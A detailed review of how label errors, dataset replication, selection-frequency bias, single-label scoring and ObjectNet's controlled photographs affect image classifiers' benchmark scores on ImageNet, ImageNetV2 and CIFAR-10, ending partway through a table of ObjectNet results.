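Correcting the labels raises GPT-5.4's accuracy by five points and EVA-02's by almost nothing. Volkov and colleagues conclude that models which rely less on labelled training data are more sensitive to label quality. Classifiers trained on ImageNet may have partly learned its annotators' habits, and so lose about as many points from the corrections as they gain.

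The five-point gain is poor evidence for that reading, because a model that makes many errors has more to gain from any answer key that accepts several labels per image. VGG-16, a 2014 network trained on ImageNet alone, rises from 71.6% on the official labels to 79.0% on ReaL. GPT-5.4 starts at nearly the same accuracy but gains less, reaching 77.5%. Some of VGG-16's gain comes from duplicate classes such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", which Volkov and colleagues had already merged when scoring GPT-5.4. A fairer test is to compare models in the table with similar accuracy on the official labels. SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and EfficientNetV2 all score about 87% on those labels, and SigLIP 2 gains 2.3 points on ReaL, twice as much as either of the others.

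An earlier stage of the project provides better evidence. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the images of 625 classes and rejected the official label on 2,972 images that show some other ImageNet class. Their published scores show how often each model repeated the rejected label on these images and how often it gave a label the annotators accepted.

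| Model | Repeated the rejected label | Gave an accepted label |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 58% | 29% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 38% |

EVA-02 is about ten percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o on images whose official label is right. When the official label is wrong, EVA-02 gives a correct name less often than GPT-4o and repeats the official label much more often. A habit learned from the training labels would explain this pattern, but general skill can't. The organisers collected the training labels in the same way as the labels being audited.

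Three other explanations need checking. The first is the format of the question, which strongly affects a chatbot's score. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o got 99.6% when it chose between the official label and three random names. It got 90.7% when the wrong names were ones that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% with all 1,000 names in the prompt. Volkov and colleagues gave the chatbots no list. They let each model describe the main object freely, then used a text model to find the nearest class name. On the 625 classes, GPT-4o scored more than five points lower in that format than with the full list, so GPT-5.4's 72.5% may well understate what it can recognise. But GPT-4o gained about as much from the corrected labels without a list (6.7 points) as with one (6.0), so the format can't account for the gain.

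Class names are harder to rule out. EVA-02 doesn't use them, and learns what "tiger cat" means entirely from the training pictures, including mislabeled ones. Chatbots and SigLIP 2 interpret the names literally. Kisel and colleagues used revised names to reduce this disadvantage, but the same research group also defined the corrected classes, so its labels may favor models that can use its names. On 47 pictures of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets whose official labels an outside expert rejected, SigLIP 2 was right on 89%, GPT-4o on 74% and EVA-02 on 57%. A revised name may have helped even here, because the group had renamed the class "black-footed ferret", whose pictures almost all show pets, to "domestic ferret".

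Finally, the models' suggestions may have influenced the annotators, who saw a vision-language model's proposals from the start. They saw chatbot suggestions only after the 2026 study had measured the pattern in the second table. The annotators also dropped their own correction entirely in about half the cases when they looked again at disputed images with a single corrected label, so some of EVA-02's "repeated" errors were right answers. The evidence still suggests that classifiers trained on ImageNet have learned some of its labelling mistakes, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

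### Cropped objects and derived test sets

To test recognition without the surrounding scene, Volkov and colleagues cut out all 96,051 objects boxed in ReImageNet and had most of the models classify each crop. EVA-02's accuracy fell 33 points, from 91.4% on whole images to 58.0% on the crops. Gemma 4's accuracy fell only 16 points, to 59.7%, slightly higher than EVA-02's.

Accuracy falls on the crops partly because the background is missing and partly because a model has to name every labelled object, including small and blurry ones. On a whole image, it can name any one of the objects, and it usually picks a large one. When the team used only the largest object in each image, EVA-02 lost 11 points. In a third version, the team widened each crop as far as possible without touching another box, which left 38,628 crops with exactly one labelled object and most of the scene. EVA-02 scored 77.8%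 on these, SigLIP 2 78.9% and Gemma 4 65.8%. EVA-02, the best ImageNet classifier, thus loses its lead over SigLIP 2 when the test singles out one object, though it remains well ahead of the chatbot, Gemma 4.

Researchers have built many further test sets on ImageNet's list of classes, and Volkov and colleagues estimated how many wrong labels these contain. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, two models that tend to make different mistakes, gave the same answer. On ImageNet itself, that shared answer contradicts the corrected labels about 5% of the time. On ImageNetV2's newer photographs, it contradicts the set's own labels 11.2% of the time. The team attributed the excess to wrong labels:

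$$(0.1115 - 0.0474) \times 6801 \approx 436 \text{ images},$$

where 6,801 is the number of ImageNetV2 images on which the two models agree. The same calculation gives 436 wrong labels among 18,574 images from ObjectNet, a set of household photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, and 2,861 among the 50,889 drawings of ImageNet-Sketch.

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, but they could also be too high. The method assumes that two agreeing models are as reliable on the new images as on ImageNet, although several of these sets consist of deliberately difficult pictures. It also compares ImageNet's corrected labels, which allow several answers, with single labels elsewhere, so some of the 436 ImageNetV2 images may show more than one object. Wrong labels can't be the main reason for the lower scores on ImageNetV2, because networks lost 5 to 8 points there even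 under Shankar and colleagues' reviewed labels.

### When label faults lower a score and when they raise it

Flaws in ImageNet's labels understate a model's accuracy when the model names a second object in the picture, uses the other name of a duplicate class, or gives the right answer for a mislabeled image. The effect is largest for models that never trained on ImageNet's labels. Correcting the labels narrows the gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 from 18.8 points to 13.7, and including the full list of classes in the prompt might narrow it further.

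A wrong label raises a model's score when the model repeats it, and some audits can't detect this. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed only predictions that had been counted as mistakes, so their review could raise a model's score but hardly lower it. They acknowledge that a wrong label stays hidden if every model predicts it. ReaL also can't detect wrong labels on the 25,111 images that its raters never saw.

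ReImageNet covers every image and shows that the second effect is substantial. By its labels, the official label is correct for 91.4% of the images that show an ImageNet class. A classifier that never gave a wrong name could therefore score at most 91.4% on the official labels, and only if it always guessed correctly which of several objects the label referred to. EVA-02 scores 91.3% on the official labels while giving a wrong name for 8.6% of the images. To reach that score, it must have received credit on at least 1,370 images for matching an official label that ReImageNet rejects.

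## Test sets rebuilt by the original procedure

Relabelling changes how answers on ImageNet's validation photographs are scored, but the photographs are still the ones researchers have used to compare models since 2012. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues at Berkeley and MIT wanted to know whether the scores hold for other photographs of the same kind, so they collected new versions of two well-known test sets, using the same sources and instructions as the original makers.

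Recht, Roelofs and colleagues began with CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). The dataset contains 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Each picture is only 32 by 32 pixels, so training takes little compute, and many researchers had tuned their models on the 10,000 test images. In their 2019 paper, the team added newer CIFAR-10 models and repeated the experiment with ImageNet.

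### Collecting the pictures again

The makers of CIFAR-10 took their pictures from Tiny Images, a database of 80 million pictures sorted by about 75,000 search terms. Students picked out pictures that fitted a class, and researchers checked their choices. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its search term, because different terms within a class lead to very different pictures. The most common term in the airplane class is "stealth bomber". They chose new pictures found under the 25 most common terms in each class, in the same proportions as in the original.

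One member of the team took the student's role and looked through the existing pictures for each word before choosing new ones. Another took the researcher's role and threw out doubtful choices. They removed near copies of pictures already in CIFAR-10 and did not run any classifier on the new images until the set was complete. The resulting set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers again looked at grids of 48 images and picked out the ones that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. The share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people accept the label. Each grid also contained some of ImageNet's validation images, so the team could measure selection frequency for the old photographs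 too.

To make the new set as difficult as the old one, they matched the selection frequencies class by class. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would too. After a final check for wrong labels, they had 10,000 images, ten per class, and called the set ImageNetV2.

### Three possible causes of a lower score

Recht and colleagues split the change in a classifier's error rate into three parts. Let $T$ be the old test set and $D$ the supply of pictures it came from, let $T'$ and $D'$ be the new test set and its supply, and let $e(\cdot)$ be the classifier's error rate on any of them. The increase in error from the old test to the new one is then

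$$e(T') - e(T) = \big[e(D) - e(T)\big] + \big[e(D') - e(D)\big] + \big[e(T') - e(D')\big].$$

The brackets contain, in this order, the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and the generalization gap.

- The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the old test flatters a classifier because researchers used that very test to choose it.
- The distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the old supply of pictures and the new one, even small ones.
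- The generalization gap is chance in the draw of the new test pictures. With 10,000 images it is at most about one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence.

The adaptivity gap can arise without cheating. Suppose researchers try 1,000 classifiers that each classify 80% of $D$ correctly and make errors independently. On 50,000 test images, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.18 points around 80%, and the luckiest classifier will score about 80.6%. If the researchers keep that classifier and publish its score, they overstate its accuracy by about 0.6 points. The overstatement can grow if they use the winner as the starting point for another 1,000 attempts and repeat this for years, a process called adaptive overfitting.

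Two scores from a single classifier can't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Recht and colleagues therefore tested many classifiers from about a decade of research. Newer models were developed after more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so adaptive overfitting should affect them most.

### Lower scores, same ranking

Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The lower score is between the winning ImageNet results of 2013 and 2014, so the drop is equivalent to about five years of progress.

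The ranking hardly changed. Models with similar scores on the old test lost similar amounts, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well. On ImageNet the line is

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2.$$

PNASNet had the highest score on the old photographs, 82.9%. The line predicts $1.11 \times 82.9 - 20.2 = 71.8\%$ for the new ones, and PNASNet scored 72.2%. On CIFAR-10 the slope is 1.69 and the constant is −72.7. The table compares the line's predictions with the actual scores for six models, in per cent. The "random features" model uses a method that predates deep networks.

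| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 |

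Both slopes are greater than 1, so a lead on the old test becomes a larger lead on the new one. A network called Shake-Shake, trained with a technique that blanks out part of each picture, led the 110-layer ResNet by about 4 points on the old CIFAR-10 images and by about 8 on the new ones.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images, and scores on those images kept rising. Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptive overfitting is an unlikely cause of the drop, because if years of tuning had produced progress only on the old test images, the newest models would have lost the most and scores on new images would have levelled off.

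The slope is good evidence that progress on the benchmark is not an illusion, but weaker evidence against small amounts of overfitting, because harder pictures alone can produce a slope above 1. A model that is almost perfect on the old test has fewer pictures near the limit of its ability, so it may lose fewer points when the pictures get harder. In relative terms, however, the best CIFAR-10 model did worse than the weak random-features model, as its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weak model's less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The slope without any overfitting is unknown, and a little overfitting in the newest models could have lowered it to the observed value.

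Recht and colleagues say their data can't exclude another possibility, that tuning on the test set may have inflated the scores of old and new models by about the same amount. The line would then shift down without flattening. To detect this, researchers would need pictures from the original collection that its makers had kept secret for years, and neither CIFAR-10 nor ImageNet has any.

For CIFAR-10, the 2019 paper describes an experiment that partly tests whether tuning had inflated scores on the old test images in particular. The team divided the 50,000 training images into five parts. For each part, they trained three networks on the other four parts plus the old test set, then tested them on the part left out. If tuning had inflated the old test scores, the networks should have done worse on the left-out images. A VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts, compared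 with 93.6% on the old test set and 84.9% on the new one. The other two networks showed the same pattern. Researchers may also have tuned their models on the training images, but special treatment of the test images can't account for a drop of eight or nine points.

### Overfitting in Kaggle competitions

More evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle splits the test data into a public part and a private part. Participants can submit many times and see their public score each time, but only the hidden private part decides the final ranking. Both parts normally come from the same source, so a large difference between the two scores would point to adaptive overfitting, with no second data collection to complicate the comparison.

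*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the public and final results of more than a hundred competitions with different kinds of data and models, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) cites numerous forum posts by participants whose public scores turned out to be inflated. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, also shows some competitions with large differences between public and private scores, though the two generally rise and fall together.

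Reusing a test set may do so little harm for at least two reasons. First, Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard that gives participants a new score only when they clearly beat their previous best, which limits how much they can learn about the test data. They point out that researchers already follow a similar rule informally, because they mostly build on methods that clearly improved the published record. Second, Mania and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply. In the example of the 1,000 classifiers, the luckiest one gained 0.6 points because the classifiers made independent errors. If classifiers mostly fail on the same pictures, a lucky or unlucky choice of test pictures shifts all their scores together, so picking the winner inflates the top score only slightly.

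Kaggle competitions are much shorter than ImageNet's history, so they can't show what happens when a whole field uses a test set for a decade. Their results do make it less likely that ordinary tuning lowers accuracy by ten points.

### Ruling out simpler causes on CIFAR-10

Overfitting was unlikely and chance variation was too small to explain the drop in accuracy, so the distribution gap remained the most likely cause. Recht and colleagues looked for it on CIFAR-10, where retraining a network takes little time.

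They first checked for duplicates. About 800 of the 10,000 old test images are near copies of training images, and most models classify nearly all of these correctly. For a network with 93% accuracy, leaving them out lowers the score by only 0.6 points. Choosing new training settings to suit the new test set raised one network's accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to the training data and testing on the other half gave 85.1% and 85.4% in two trials, compared with 84.9% without the added images.

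They also trained networks to tell old test images from new ones, much as Torralba and Efros had done with whole collections in "Name That Dataset". The best network was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks had only 3,200 training images, so this doesn't prove that the two sets are alike, but any difference between them is far less obvious than the differences between the collections Torralba and Efros used in 2011.

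Nine graduate students labeled the pictures that the most models had misclassified, 500 from the old set and 115 from the new. Four students did better on the old pictures and five on the new ones, and the nine averaged 0.8 percentage points higher on the new pictures. These results don't suggest that the new pictures are harder for people, but with only 115 of them, each student's score on the new set is uncertain by about eight points either way, and the team called the experiment preliminary.

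### Three selections from one pool

The distribution gap was easier to study on ImageNet, because the team had workers' votes on every candidate picture. They made two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, changing only the rule for choosing among them. Threshold0.7 contains ten pictures per class from those that at least 70% of the workers had selected. TopImages contains the ten pictures per class with the highest selection frequencies. The main version, MatchedFrequency, is the one most researchers mean by ImageNetV2.

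| Set | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The changes are averages over all models, in percentage points, compared with the old validation set. Average top-1 accuracy varies by almost 14 points depending on the rule, which is about the gap between the best network of 2018 and the weakest one since AlexNet. All three sets contain pictures that the team had checked and most workers had accepted. A benchmark's makers could therefore have made the same classifiers look much better or worse through a choice that few readers would notice.

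In the same experiment, the old validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, the lowest of any set, yet models did better on them than on the new images that averaged 0.85. If selection frequency measures difficulty, either the old images are easier than their frequency suggests or the new ones are harder.

### How noisy votes made ImageNetV2 harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the matching of selection frequencies. They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Pile A holds coins rigged to land heads, and pile B holds fair coins. To find coins in pile B that behave like those in pile A, someone flips each one ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will pass. The chosen coins match the rigged ones on those ten flips, but they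 will land heads only about half the time on the next ten.

The same thing happens with photographs, in four steps:

1. Every picture has a true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. Ten workers give only an estimate, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low.
2. The Flickr pool contains many poor pictures. Among those that got, say, seven or eight votes out of ten, many are mediocre pictures that happened to get generous workers.
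3. The pictures in ImageNet had already passed a vote when its makers chose them. Among those with seven or eight votes, more are good pictures that happened to get strict workers.
4. Matching the votes therefore pairs good old pictures with worse new ones. The original votes can't reveal the mistake, because the team used those same votes to choose the pictures.

More workers would reduce the bias but not remove it. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model. With $n$ workers per picture, a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the new set has the selection frequencies of ImageNet, and the rest has those of the unfiltered Flickr pool. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how selection frequencies vary within the pool. If both are 2, the share that matches the unfiltered pool is 29% with 10 workers and 9% with 40.

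To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues showed all of ImageNetV2 and part of ImageNet to new workers, 40 per picture. The workers selected the ImageNet pictures 85.2% of the time and the ImageNetV2 pictures 80.7% of the time. ImageNetV2 was now 4.5 points behind, after being two points ahead in the first experiment. Both rates were higher than in that experiment, probably because Engstrom's team paid more and admitted only workers with a good record. These changes should affect both sets alike, since the workers didn't know which set each picture came from.

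The original votes support the same conclusion when different workers choose and check the pictures. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the workers, the remaining workers selected the chosen pictures 2 to 3 percentage points less often than those five had. In another check, reducing the number of votes per picture from ten to five increased the models' accuracy drop from 12 to 14 percentage points, as the theory predicts.

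Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how the models would have scored on a correctly matched set. They gave more weight to ImageNetV2 pictures with high selection frequencies, so that the frequencies matched those of the old pictures, and recalculated each model's accuracy. The average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained because a frequency calculated from 40 votes is only an estimate, so they used two methods to remove more of it. The jackknife, a standard method that leaves out one worker at a time to see how the result depends on the number of workers, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies, which treats the votes as random draws, reduced it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

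By this estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points come from pictures that were harder than intended. The remainder is less certain than its margin of error suggests, because the calculation depends on assumptions about the shape of the curves. It could also be too large. The model ignores that some workers are stricter than others with every picture. The old pictures also had to satisfy two groups of workers, one from about 2010 and one from the replication, while the new pictures had to satisfy only the second.

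The correction also changes the evidence on overfitting. The slope of the line falls from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09), so better models no longer lose clearly less than weaker ones. Overfitting that inflated all scores equally would produce a slope of 1, and Recht and colleagues left that possibility open. But the correction also reduces how much overfitting of any kind could explain, because overfitting and all other causes together account for only the remaining 3.6 points.

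Engstrom and colleagues' result explains how harder pictures got into ImageNetV2, and it confirms that models are sensitive to a property that the makers of a test set can easily misjudge. It doesn't mean that the models are really 8 points more accurate on new photographs. PNASNet still gets 28% of ImageNetV2 wrong under top-1 scoring.

### How much of the drop comes from single labels

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute most of the drop in accuracy to scoring that accepts only one label per photograph. If more of the new photographs show several objects, a classifier that correctly names an object other than the labeled one will lose more points on the new set than on the old.

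They tested 315 networks on both sets. For the old photographs they used the ReaL labels by Beyer and colleagues. For the new ones they used labels from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), an earlier project led by Anzaku. By these labels, 16% of the old photographs and 48% of the new ones have more than one correct answer.

With the official labels, the networks lost between 6 and 14 points. When any correct label counted, the loss shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 networks lost less than one. Anzaku and colleagues also used a stricter score. If a picture had three labels, they checked how well the network's first three guesses matched them. They averaged the results separately for pictures with one label, two labels and so on, then gave each group equal weight. The loss by this measure was between 0 and 6 points. They concluded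 that the drop comes largely from single-label scoring.

The main weakness of this study is that different projects labelled the old and new sets. The ReaL project accepted 57,553 labels for 46,837 old pictures, or 1.2 per picture, while the labels for the new set average at least 1.9. A classifier is more likely to be marked correct when more labels are accepted, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from more generous annotators rather than from photographs that contain more objects. Volkov and colleagues found about twice as many old pictures with several classes as the ReaL project did. Anzaku and colleagues report in their own review of earlier work that Shankar and colleagues applied one procedure to 1,000 pictures from each set. They found several labels on 30.0% of the old pictures and 34.4% of the new, a difference of about 4 points rather than 32.

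The printed formula for the stricter score counts agreement over all 1,000 classes, including the 998 or so that are neither in the picture nor among the guesses. A completely wrong answer to a picture with one label would then score 99.8%. Published scores on a related test are around 70%, so the actual calculation must have been different, and readers can't tell from the formula what a loss of 6 points means.

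Some of the study's results also conflict with its conclusion. The typical network usually still did worse on the new set under the stricter score, even among pictures with the same number of labels. Anzaku and colleagues acknowledge that the number of labels doesn't explain the whole drop.

Shankar and colleagues provide a better estimate, because the same reviewers judged both sets of photographs. Under their labels, networks lost 5 to 8 points, compared with 11 to 14 under the official labels. The two groups of networks are not identical, but single-label scoring appears to account for roughly half of the drop. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives another reason not to attribute the rest to wrong labels. Relabelling projects with similar methods found that wrong labels are less common in ImageNetV2 (11.9%) than in ImageNet (15.7%).

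### The comparison with trained people

Unlike the networks, the five trained people in the 2020 trial did about equally well on both sets under the same answer key. This limits both critiques, because people should also have lost accuracy if the new photographs were harder in every sense or if the scoring were unfair to anyone who names a second object.

It doesn't refute Engstrom and colleagues, because a picture can be harder for networks and for hurried people without being too hard for a trained person. The Mechanical Turk workers in their experiment accepted the official label 4.5 points less often for the new pictures. These workers looked through a grid of 48 pictures for a small payment, while the people in the trial had long training and plenty of time for each picture. If an object is small or partly hidden, a few more workers may reject the label and some networks may get it wrong,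 while a careful person still recognises the object.

Selection frequency accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points in one analysis, and single-label scoring for about half of the drop in another, which adds up to more than the whole drop. The two effects probably overlap, because a worker is less likely to accept "desk" for a picture in which a laptop and a mug hide most of the desk. None of these studies applied both corrections to the same models and pictures, so how much of the drop would remain after both is still in dispute.

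The size of the drop also depends on the models. Guo tested 36 models trained on much larger collections than ImageNet, many of them on pictures paired with text. They averaged 79% on the old photographs and 72% on the new ones, a drop of 7 points. The line from 2019, which describes earlier models, predicts 67.5% on the new photographs, a drop of more than 11 points.

Neither critique explains the results on CIFAR-10. Its replication did not match noisy votes, since two researchers chose the pictures themselves, and a picture rarely fits more than one of its ten classes. A typical ResNet still lost 8 points on the new pictures. The original team of students may have taken the clearest pictures and left slightly harder ones. Recht and colleagues kept the new set small to limit this effect, and only one of the 250 search words, "alley cat", came close to running out of usable pictures. They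 suspect that people judged the pictures slightly differently, but they could not identify what made the new ones harder for the networks.

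## ObjectNet and other newly photographed or selected test sets

ImageNetV2's pictures, like ImageNet's, came from the web. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) at MIT and IBM commissioned new photographs instead, because people choose which pictures to put online. People seldom upload a chair lying on its side or a teapot on a bed, so a test built from uploads contains few such pictures.

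### Photographs taken to order

Barbu and colleagues compare their method to the controls in a scientific experiment. A drug trial assigns patients to the drug or the placebo at random, so that age or wealth can't explain the result. In ImageNet, an object's class partly predicts its background and position, so a classifier can use those cues to label some images correctly without recognising the object. Placing and rotating objects at random stops the cues from predicting the class. Barbu and colleagues said in a question-and-answer post that such controls are standard in other sciences, but that AI researchers had often neglected them because the data is difficult to collect.

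The group hired 5,982 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw the names of ten household objects and picked one they had at home to photograph. The instructions set the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), the viewpoint (from the top, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations, all at random. An animation showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the required position. The box then appeared on the phone's camera screen as a guide. For almost all classes, workers saw no example pictures, because examples might have led them to pick typical-looking objects.

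Workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the group kept 50,000 in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. The most common fault, in 23% of the photographs, was showing a screen instead of a real object. The control is also imperfect, because workers could match a rotation only to within about 20 degrees, some objects are hard to stand on end, and hands appear more often with some classes than with others. The set contains nothing alive, dangerous or too big to move.

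ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using its images to adjust a model's parameters. Each image has a one-pixel red border, which researchers remove before testing. The border makes it easier to find copies that have ended up in training data.

### A drop of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018). On the 113 classes the two datasets share, top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap did not narrow. ResNet-152 recognised 60 to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% of plates, pitchers and French presses.

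To find the causes, Barbu and colleagues compared ResNet-152's accuracy across background rooms, rotations and viewpoints. Accuracy in the best and worst settings differed by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They conclude that these three factors explain much of the drop.

The breakdown is weaker evidence than it looks, because they ranked the settings separately for each class, from most to least accurate, before averaging over classes. Some setting always comes out best, even if the settings make no difference. A class has about 164 pictures, or 41 per room. At an accuracy of 29%, the score for one room then varies by chance with a standard deviation of

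$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.07,$$

or seven points, and the best of four such scores exceeds the worst by about 14 points on average. The same calculation gives about 10 points for the three viewpoints. Background may still matter a great deal, but this comparison can't show it.

The group also made a one-time exception to its licence and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on part of ObjectNet. Top-1 accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures per class, to 45% with 16 and to 50% with 64. Barbu and colleagues call these gains small because, in an earlier survey of 11 other datasets, 8 pictures per class raised accuracy by about 37 points. They argue that a few examples should have removed most of the difficulty if it came from some peculiarity of phone pictures.

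The comparison is uneven because ResNet-152 had already been trained on the 113 classes, so it had less to learn from the first few pictures. On all 313 classes, most of which were new to it, the network reached only 23% accuracy with 8 pictures per class and 31% with 64. This result supports the group's view, although retraining one layer can only recombine features the rest of the network already detects.

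### Borji's test on isolated objects

Many ObjectNet pictures show a cluttered room, while most ImageNet pictures show one main object, which is another difference the experiment did not control for. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, objected that the original test mixed up recognising an object with finding it among others. A network that answers "pillow" for a picture of a banana on a bed may have correctly recognised a pillow that is also in the picture.

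Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and ran networks on the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures for whole pictures, and 20 to 30 points higher than when Borji ran the whole pictures through the same code. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. The second comparison is fairer because only the cropping differs, but Borji's scores for whole pictures were lower than the published ones, possibly because the original group averaged over several altered copies of each picture. A revision of *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a study of networks with much larger training sets, also reports a solid improvement from Borji's boxes.

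Borji estimates that a gap of at least 15 points to ImageNet would remain even if the whole 30 points were added to the published scores, and a gap of 25 to 35 points with the smaller improvement. The re-analysis therefore does not overturn the main finding that networks trained on ImageNet do much worse on photographs from people's homes, but it attributes a large part of the loss to the scene around the object rather than to the object's unusual position. Someone who photographs a kitchen counter with a phone still gets the accuracy for whole pictures, because nobody draws a box around the object first.

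Cropping removes most of the background, one of the three things the original group had randomised, so Borji's result can't separate the effect of clutter from that of an unexpected room. Borji also didn't crop the ImageNet pictures for comparison.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested framing more broadly in *ImageNet-Hard*. They made 324 versions of each picture by zooming in and out at nine positions, and counted a network as correct if it got any version right. ResNet-50 succeeded on 97% of ImageNet pictures and 77% of ObjectNet pictures. This test is very lenient, because random guessing among 113 classes would succeed at least once on about 94% of pictures. ResNet-50 still misclassified every version of the other 23% of ObjectNet pictures, so better framing alone would not have corrected those errors.

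### How hard the pictures are for people

Borji noticed many ObjectNet pictures that are difficult even for people, such as a printer in dim light or a shovel mostly hidden by a hand. Barbu and colleagues reported that seven annotators were about 95% accurate, but called the result preliminary. The annotators listed the objects in a scene, which is easier than guessing which single object the label refers to.

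*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), a study at the University of Plymouth, shows how much the gap between people and models depends on the task. In one experiment, people typed a single word for the object that stood out. With unlimited time they were right on 94% of whole pictures, while CoCa, a vision-language model choosing from ImageNet's 1,000 class names, was right on 70%. When each picture appeared for only 50 milliseconds, people's accuracy fell to 71%. Isolating the object raised it to 83%, so clutter lowered people's accuracy at this speed about as much as it lowered networks' accuracy in the smaller of Borji's two estimates. In another experiment, where people and models chose among ten classes, CoCa matched the 92% accuracy of people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds.

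The 94% is probably too high for ObjectNet as a whole. The researchers used only pictures that all eight volunteers in an earlier round had named correctly, which removed the ones people find hard.

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, directly measured how hard pictures are for people to recognise. They took about 2,500 pictures each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, in 50 shared classes, and cropped them around the object. Each picture appeared for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupts visual processing, and the viewer then chose one of 50 names. Seven people saw each picture at each of six durations. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which more than half of the viewers recognised the object. The analysis covers 200,382 answers about 4,771 pictures.

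The two sets were about equally hard for people, and hard pictures were rare in both. But networks did worse on ObjectNet, and the gap between the sets was wider for pictures that people needed longer to recognise. This is good evidence that ObjectNet's difficulty for networks doesn't come mainly from objects that nobody could recognise. The comparison provides little evidence about clutter, which the cropping had removed.

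Mayo and colleagues also found that networks' accuracy falls steeply on pictures with long viewing times, while people given 10 seconds stay accurate. People's accuracy is partly guaranteed by the grading, because a picture gets a viewing time of 10 seconds only if most people recognise it by then. But twelve other people, tested in a laboratory on 200 of the pictures, were also almost always right after 10 seconds. Within most families of models, larger versions narrowed the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet on easy pictures but hardly at all on hard ones. CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, was the exception. Nearly 90% of a typical score comes from pictures that are easy for people, so an average can rise for years without much progress on harder ones.

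### ObjectNet scores from 2019 to 2026

The gap that persisted from AlexNet to PNASNet shrank quickly once researchers trained models on web pictures and their accompanying text. These models need no training on the test's classes because they match each picture to the written class names (zero-shot classification).

The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent. The AlexNet and ResNet-50 scores are from Taesiri and colleagues. The CLIP scores are from *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* by Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023). The last four rows are from *MoE-ViE*, a Meta paper by Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026).

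| Model | Training data | ObjectNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 14.2 | 56.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 36.2 | 75.8 |
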